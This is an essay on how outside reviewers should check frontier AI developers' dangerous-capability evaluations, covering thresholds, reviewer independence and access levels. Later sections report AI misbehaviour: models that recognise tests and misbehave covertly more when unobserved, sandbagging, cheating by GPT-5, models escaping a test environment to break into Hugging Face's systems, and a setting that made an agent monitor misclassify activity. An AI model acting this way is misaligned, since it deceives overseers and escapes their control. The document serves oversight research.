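Anthropic concluded that its July models had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that it held this view with less confidence. It reached this conclusion partly because AI could not yet replace its whole research staff. CoBench tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic would expect about 85% from a model that could fully substitute for its researchers.

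A number is an improvement on the February survey, but a reviewer should ask what the 85% is based on. Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, so the score depends partly on which tasks remained. It is also easier to test whether a model can find the cause of an already solved problem than whether it can decide which problem to work on. Even if the 85% were well founded, it would be a threshold for replacing the staff rather than for doubling the pace of progress.

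Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic's Opus models were on the earlier trend in the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while its Mythos models were several months ahead of that trend. Anthropic didn't think AI had caused the jump to Mythos. It accepted that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two.

*Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, explains that a fourfold gain in each person's productivity doesn't mean that progress doubles. Suppose half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half four times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast.

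In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In October, METR had also studied how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Capabilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

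That interval includes 2, so whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on the rule for handling uncertainty. If Anthropic has to act only when the whole interval is above 2, the threshold has not been crossed. If Anthropic may say "not crossed" only when the whole interval is below 2, it can't say that here. The second rule suits an early warning better, because a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while a missed crossing defeats the purpose of having a warning. The estimate is for October, so it can't settle what was true in July.

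The wording also leaves open how much of a doubling AI must account for. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, so AI alone has made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic could reasonably count this as a doubling plausibly attributable to AI or not, and a reviewer should get it to choose before the figures are available.

Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that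 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The date matters because Anthropic has promised to do four things by the time its models reach the threshold. It plans to have completed ambitious security projects, kept and analysed logs of all critical AI development, assessed its models' alignment systematically, and made its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public bounty programmes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to finishing all of this, and that finishing it wouldn't be enough. If the models have already reached the threshold, any unfinished work is late.

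### Fixed rules and overall judgement

Developers have some good reasons not to bind themselves to a numerical cut-off. Tests saturate, as Anthropic's did, and a cut-off that seemed sensible a year ago may now flag a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's charge that the February version of Anthropic's framework abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary flexibility.

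Judgement can also catch what a multiple-choice score misses, such as the over-optimistic planning that specialists noticed in Mythos 5.1.

But flexibility makes it easy to explain away an unwelcome result. Mahajan reports in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* that Claude Opus 5 scored about as well as the more restricted Mythos 5, or better, on nearly every automated test of chemical and biological knowledge. Despite these scores, and without time for uplift studies, Anthropic judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous because it was a worse model in general and an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but calls the reasoning deeply flawed.

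Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger evidence before they do, especially with a release pending. He also expects companies to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he thinks the written rule is a poor guide to what they will do, whether or not a model crosses the threshold.

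These positions are largely compatible, because a number can set the default and judgement can override it. Overriding the default to release a model should be harder than overriding it to hold one back. Specialists who are worried about a model that scored below the cut-off should be free to hold it back without proving that it is dangerous. Anthropic already does something similar when it treats a model as having a capability without proof that it does. Before releasing a model that scored above the cut-off, the developer could be required to write down what has changed since it set the rule and show this to an outside reviewer, much as FDA needs a substantial new scientific issue to withdraw from an agreed trial design.

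A reviewer who works with the same developer over several releases can also count how often the developer overrides its decision rule. If it has done so four times, and each time released a model sooner as a result, the reviewer should give the written threshold little weight in the next decision.

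## Who is competent and independent enough to review

Competence and independence often conflict, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned at the companies that build them. A reviewer who has followed a developer through several releases knows its habits, but may also depend on it for access or work.

### The skills a review needs

| What the reviewer checks | Skill needed | What someone without the skill might miss |
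|---|---|---|
| Whether the test measures the danger | Knowledge of biological, chemical or hacking threats | An attacker could pay someone else to do the step that the model failed |
| Whether the evaluators drew out the model's best performance | Hands-on work with models, including fine-tuning | The score stopped rising because the harness lost track of earlier work |
| Whether the numbers support the conclusion | Measurement and statistics | A study of 40 people found no significant uplift but couldn't exclude a large one |
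| Whether a study of people was fair | Experimental design with human participants | The researchers followed up only the answers that pointed to danger |

No organisation that has reviewed these evaluations appears to be strong in all four areas. METR has long experience of drawing out what models can do, and its own randomised trials with programmers helped it find the faults in Anthropic's staff survey. But METR has said it lacked the expertise to judge one claim about biological and cyber risks.

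SecureBio has the biological knowledge. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing whether the model would help people evade biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models at the same stage. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The test required a specialist to choose the requests, though not to count the refusals.

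Hacking tests need other specialists. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Judging whether such a network is realistic takes someone who has defended real networks. AISI probably comes closest to covering the whole list, since it also studies elicitation and sandbagging, but its July hacking evaluation had faulty prompts and no live monitoring designed for it. Another reader of the plan might have caught these problems.

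Developers already use more than one reviewer. OpenAI used METR, SecureBio and an independent researcher for gpt-oss, and Anthropic names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

The range of reviewers' expertise matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose a design has one serious fault in its biology and one in its statistics. A biologist has a 70% chance of finding the first and a 10% chance of finding the second, and for a statistician the figures are reversed. If reviewers work independently, two biologists will find both faults about 17% of the time, while a biologist and a statistician will find both about 53% of the time.

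When specialists divide a review, each may assume that somebody else has checked how the parts fit together. One member of the team should be responsible for checking the whole argument, from the threat scenario to the release decision.

### Who could do the reviewing

A government institute can employ specialists full time, doesn't need a developer's money, and may be able to see secret intelligence about real attackers. But AISI generally needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and it belongs to the British government department that also promotes the country's technology industry. Governments' priorities also change. The ten-member international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name and now focuses on the science of evaluation, according to its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). That focus could still help reviewers, since much of what they check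 is measurement.

A specialist non-profit can usually move faster. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access. The drawback is that such organizations are small, which affects their security as well as their expertise. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of computing credit on public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody saw sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security.

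A rival developer has the strongest elicitation skills and enough computing power to repeat a large experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour in 2025, so the arrangement is possible. But a rival gains if a competitor's release is delayed, and it may be lenient about a weak method that it uses itself. Developers would also hesitate to show a competitor their training methods.

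Academic referees are often good at statistics and experiments with people, and they usually lose nothing if a release is delayed. But they are slow, and many have little practice with the newest systems. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical academic paper tested models well behind the best available, so a referee from the same fields might not recognise a weak harness.

A standing panel could combine these skills, much as a data monitoring committee brings together doctors and statisticians for a drug trial. Its members would also remember what the developer promised at the last review. Part-time members can't spend weeks rebuilding a harness, so the panel would need money to pay others to do it.

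For a developer that releases a model every few months, the best arrangement seems to be a panel with a few permanent members who cover statistics, elicitation and human studies, plus threat specialists who join for particular tests. A rival's engineers could give evidence to the panel without having a say in its conclusions.

### How far experts agree

Well-chosen experts may still disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement about proposals for AI safety research. This is a reasonable comparison for methodology review before testing, because in both cases the reader judges a method without seeing results.

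Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, so agreement couldn't rise just because partners had persuaded each other.

Agreement was 53% before discussion, little better than chance. After discussion, it was 68%, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The increase reflects both the discussion and the removal of less confident answers, so it doesn't show how much discussion alone helped. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

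The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. They kept only pairs in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, so agreement on borderline designs is probably lower.

Conference peer review is no more consistent. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. They disagreed on 43 of them, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The scores predicted later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones.

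Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for methodology review, which mostly looks for bad designs, although the finding relies on citations, a crude measure of quality.

A single reviewer's approval is weak evidence. Reviewers should write down their findings separately before they meet, before a confident colleague can sway them. They should keep both the original and revised findings. If three of them drop an objection after discussion, a reader will want to know whether they had misread the plan or given in to pressure.

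### AI models as reviewers

Using AI models would make review faster and cheaper, but the results so far are poor. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it was worse than the human estimate and perhaps no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

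Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal fitted it. A methodology reviewer would make a similar mistake by approving a biology test because it closely matches the developer's description, without asking whether an attacker needs the skill it measures.

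Models have also done badly at designing evaluations. METR asked them to propose new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task without an answer key.

In blinded reviews of research proposals for *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts found that the AI-written ones came closest to human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in likelihood of success. This suggests that an AI-written plan may look better than it is, and a hurried reviewer could easily approve a well-written plan for a test that won't work.

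Training may make models better reviewers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, report that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging the quality of management research ideas, but models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did better. However, few methodology reviews of dangerous capability evaluations exist to train on. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of examples from machine learning, with 1,099 proposals and conference reviewers' scores for their soundness. Training or testing a model on such scores would carry over some of the reviewers' inconsistency.

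For now, AI models are better suited to checks with a definite answer. They can search thousands of transcripts for crashed tools, recalculate confidence intervals or compare the final report with the dated plan. People should still decide whether the task is relevant and whether the evaluators tried hard enough. The reviewer should avoid relying only on a model from the company under review, because it could miss the same problems as the model being tested.

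### Payment, credit and continued access

A competent reviewer may still have reasons to please the developer, most obviously payment. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers organisations that place staff inside a developer. It would bar them from accepting payment that depends on their findings, being owned or governed by a leading AI company, or having other significant business with the company they evaluate.

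The Forum's last condition could exclude large consulting firms. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses, so anyone applying the condition would have to ask how much that partnership is worth.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free computing credit. It uses the credit for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An organisation that builds its wider work around free credit would find it hard to do without. A developer could reduce the pressure this puts on a reviewer by committing to a fixed amount of credit in advance, whatever the reviewer concludes.

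Continued access is probably a stronger influence than credit. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023 and says it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public models, but it would lose access to the early versions and internal information that make its reports unusual.

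There is some evidence that METR criticises developers anyway. It objected to Anthropic's survey, and it questioned Anthropic's verdict on the early warning threshold soon after Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so neither case shows what would happen if it thought a release should be stopped.

Reviewers who produce tests have another interest to declare. OpenAI used SecureBio's biology tests on gpt-oss and also invited SecureBio to review the evaluation. SecureBio knows those tests best, but another specialist should judge whether they were the right ones to use. Commercial firms can also gain from rules that require more review. Desai (2026), in a November *Schellman CEO* article subtitled "Who audits the AI auditors?", discusses accredited AI assurance, which her company sells, as the article discloses at the top.

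### The criticisms of autumn 2026

Evaluators' independence became a subject of public dispute in September, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

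METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. The comparison with banks is also weak, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Other critics focused on who funds the evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities behind many evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would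 trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

These connections don't show that anyone changed a finding, but METR's own conflict-of-interest policy doesn't require such proof. Under that policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less, and some clearly would.

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce had already begun to use it. The standard prohibits the developer from controlling the evaluator, requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist.

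Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. One question on it is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out past and future jobs. One person on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, but the correct answer to that question was still no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have been open about the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. In another case, a METR report that covered OpenAI credited a former OpenAI employee whose recent job isn't mentioned in the report's checklist.

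Scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The Forum could fairly easily cover a similar period and add a question about job offers.

Competitors' influence over evaluators is harder to deal with. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

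Under American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. This compromise would suit AI reviews, because barring everyone who had worked for a developer would remove much of the elicitation expertise. A former employee could explain how a harness works, and somebody else could decide whether it was good enough.

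Bak-Coleman published the second post on 3 December 2026, so the Forum has had little time to answer it in detail. In September, Cotra (2026) had published *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, again writing personally rather than for METR. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies rarely make claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. This partly answers the critics, since a perfectly independent auditor would face the same problem. But it also makes independence more important, because readers who can't check a judgement against a settled method have to trust the person making it.

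### Accreditation and who chooses the reviewer

Developers currently choose the outsiders who assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum recruiting the first contributors. A common fund would make it harder for one company to punish a reviewer by withdrawing its money. But the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers, so it should have no say in who reviews whom.

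Accreditation is also at an early stage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the AI assurance industry as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Partnership on AI recommends professional associations that agree on the skills members need, vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members when necessary. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

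A badly designed scheme could do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that outside assessment may end up protecting companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accredited reviewer with a narrow remit could similarly lend credibility to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, without having examined that claim.

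An accrediting body should also test whether reviewers can do the job. It could give applicants the records of old evaluations with planted faults, such as a broken tool or a cut-off chosen after the results were known, along with some sound evaluations to identify applicants who object to everything. An applicant who found 16 of 20 planted faults would have an estimated miss rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Applicants should take the test in teams, since no individual is likely to have all four skills. The examiners would have to keep updating the faults as evaluators make new kinds of mistakes.

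## How much access reviewers need

Even a skilled and independent reviewer can judge only what the developer lets them see. Access can range from the public report to the model's inner workings, and each addition lets the reviewer answer new questions about the evaluation.

### What each kind of access is for

| Access | What the reviewer can find out | Why they couldn't with less |
|---|---|---|
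| Public report | What the developer claims, and whether the published scores fit the claim | They would have no claim to check |
| Full plan and unredacted report | Whether the task, cut-off and decision rule make sense | Public reports often leave out the decision rule and much of the elicitation |
| Transcripts and scoring code | Why the model failed, and whether the scoring followed the plan | A plan describes only what the evaluators meant to do |
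| Interviews with staff | What the evaluators tried and dropped | People rarely write down every abandoned idea |
| Rerunning the tests | Whether the result survives a better prompt or a larger budget | Transcripts cover only the setups that the developer chose |
| Helpful-only model and reasoning traces | Whether the model refused, and sometimes whether it failed on purpose | The released model's score mixes refusals with lack of skill |
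| Fine-tuning | Whether further training brings out a skill that prompts missed | A model may hold back a skill whatever the prompt |
| Model internals | Whether the model recognised the test without writing so | A reasoning trace contains only what the model wrote down |

To review a written plan, a reviewer needs only the first two rows, some sample tasks and perhaps a conversation with the evaluators. They can do this before the new model exists, and some serious faults are visible at this stage. For example, anyone who read Anthropic's staff questionnaire could see, without using the model, that it offered no answer below 50%.

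Checking that the evaluators followed the plan requires more access. The reviewer needs the dated plan, a log of every run, the transcripts and the scoring code. Suppose the plan requires evaluators to repeat any attempt in which a tool crashes, but in 20 of 400 attempts they counted a crash as an ordinary failure. A reviewer who reads 60 transcripts at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. That figure doesn't apply if the developer picks the 60, because someone looking for clear examples will tend to leave out the crashes.

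The original materials are worth asking for even when a summary exists. For Anthropic's survey, the follow-up messages would have shown whether their wording pressured anyone to change an answer.

Evaluators can follow a sensible plan exactly and still miss a capability. To look for one they missed, the reviewer has to run the model or ask someone else to, and this is when access starts to get expensive for the developer.

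### Model access, information and time

In their January 2026 paper on outside evaluators, Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things that a developer can give or withhold. They combine these into three access levels, each including the model access of the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
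|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Asking questions, reading reasoning traces, using helpful-only versions, switching safety filters off | Statements about what the tests found | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

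Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the right one-word answer, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% directly. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally. Gradients show how small changes to the model would change its output.

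The levels are meant to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards, and Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code. This is their own reading of the Code, and they warn that following best practice doesn't necessarily satisfy it.

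Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. Taken literally, this would require AL3 for most rule-out claims about leading models, since release decisions often depend on them. They think developers could already provide AL2, but they describe AL3 as experimental, and in January they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried such deep access on a closed model.

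The levels suit outsiders who run their own tests better than they suit methodology reviewers. Reviewers get full transcripts of the developer's tests only at AL3, which also includes activations and gradients. A methodology reviewer needs the transcripts first and may never need the rest. Charnock and colleagues let developers mix the levels, so a methodology reviewer could reasonably ask for AL3 information and AL1 access to the model.

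Time has often been the scarcest of the three. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work. Methodology reviewers can avoid some of these problems by reading the plan before the model is ready, but they still need time to read a large set of transcripts.

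### Trusting the developer's documents

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, roughly the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At AAL-3, they make fewer assumptions still. At AAL-4, auditing is continuous, and auditors can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

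These levels are for audits that also cover matters such as a company's security, but the same distinction applies to reviewing a single test. A reviewer who trusts the developer's documents assumes they are genuine and complete and checks whether they support the conclusion. To guard against deception, the reviewer needs evidence that would have been hard for the developer to alter or leave out.

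Suppose the developer's log lists 400 attempts that used 2 billion tokens, but the company's computing records show that the evaluation team used 3.5 billion. The other 1.5 billion may have gone on fixing bugs, or on 300 more attempts that nobody logged. Even careful sampling of the log won't reveal any unlogged attempts, but the computing records give the reviewer a reason to ask about them. Those records also come from the developer, which is partly why deception is so hard to rule out.

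Written assurances are an easier option. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist of questions that METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR still had to trust OpenAI, but a company takes a bigger risk by answering a direct question falsely than by leaving something out of a report.

For most methodology reviews, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters more than guarding against forgery. The faults outsiders have found so far, such as an inflated baseline or a missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a no, look like mistakes or wishful thinking, which a reviewer can catch with better documents.

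### The case for access to model internals

If a model deceives the evaluators, honest documents from the developer won't help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals. It focuses mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

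In one experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3. When Apollo removed passages that described the situation as a possible test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send the model questions can't do this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

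Reviewers also need access to more than a model's reasoning, because the model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned its suspicion at a rate of only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

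Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have, at minimum, full reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations. In general, outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. For example, if a developer can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

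Apollo tests models for deception and AVERI promotes auditing, so both have a stake in how much access reviewers get. Even so, the evidence is strong for tests of whether a model misbehaves. It is weaker for dangerous capability evaluations, because the figures concern how models behave rather than how well they perform difficult tasks. In AISI's sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed hidden ability better than readings of internal activity did, so a reviewer who can get only one of the two should usually choose fine-tuning.

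Parity is useful even for a reviewer who never uses the model directly. The reviewer could ask the developer to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, repeat the biology test and share the transcripts from both runs.

### Leaks, theft and staff time

Deeper access creates risks for the developer and, because of the subject matter, for everyone else. Transcripts from a helpful-only model may contain usable information about a pathogen. Fine-tuning data can show an attacker how to bring out the same skill.

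Theft of the model itself would be worse. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out details such as a model's size, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. The danger is smaller if the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators work with it there. A reviewer who only reads documents poses almost no risk to the model, though the documents may contain trade secrets.

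METR's precautions show what handling such material involves. Its confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, sorts information into six levels. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns that a calendar entry can give away a secret, as can confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something.

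An attacker stole METR's access key a month later. METR (2026) explains that a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. The attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credit over three weeks. Nobody noticed at first because METR's usage was often heavy and it wasn't paying for the credit.

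The separation between projects limited the damage, because the researcher had no sensitive access. But in May METR found that the separation had failed and some sensitive output had ended up in a database meant for ordinary data. A bug in a public website made it possible in principle to read that output. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

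METR had a security certificate called SOC 2 Type I. A Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Developers should therefore ask a reviewer for evidence that its precautions work in practice, much as the reviewer asks for evidence that evaluators followed their plan.

Access also takes up people's time. The developer has to vet reviewers, set up their accounts and answer their questions. Reviewers have to put off other work, and few organisations are qualified to review these evaluations. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the developer would save time for both the developer and the reviewers.

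### On-site review and secure enclaves

Developers can limit leaks by bringing the reviewer to the material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. It borrows precautions from other industries. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away.

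In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A wrong setting in a capability evaluation's harness could be just as hard to spot from outside.

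Working on site also exposes reviewers to information they don't need for the review, such as overheard conversations about unrelated projects. The later paper by Charnock and colleagues therefore suggests keeping reviewers away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. The developer may also want reviewers to use its computers, and may log what they do. If so, reviewers need somewhere else to discuss their conclusions, or the developer could learn of a criticism and start arguing against it before the review is finished.

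Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. This also protects the reviewer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, because a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions beforehand.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early trial in which staff from AISI and Anthropic used the method with a biology dataset and an open-source model standing in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used the method with one of its own models. The private questions came from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for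 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Flaws in the software around an enclave can make it insecure. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that uses enclaves to process private messages, including eight that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

For methodology review, an enclave is most useful when the reviewer wants to run a secret set of questions on the developer's model. It is much less helpful for understanding why the evaluators chose a task or gave up on a prompt. A locked room where the reviewer can read the plan and transcripts and ask someone questions would usually be more useful, and it is available now.

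### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* appeared in September 2026, soon after several AI companies promised outsiders access to their operations. The objection in its title is a good one, because a reviewer can read thousands of transcripts and learn little about a rule-out claim if nobody has said what would count against it. An impressive description of the access may also lead the public to assume the reviewer checked more than they did.

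Apollo Research strongly favours deeper access but accepts part of this. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings. It recommends organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify.

But poor access has held back past reviews. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. O'Brien complains more broadly that outside evaluators lack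 the time and model access for rigorous testing.

Better access has also let reviewers reach conclusions they couldn't have reached from scores alone. An AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating.

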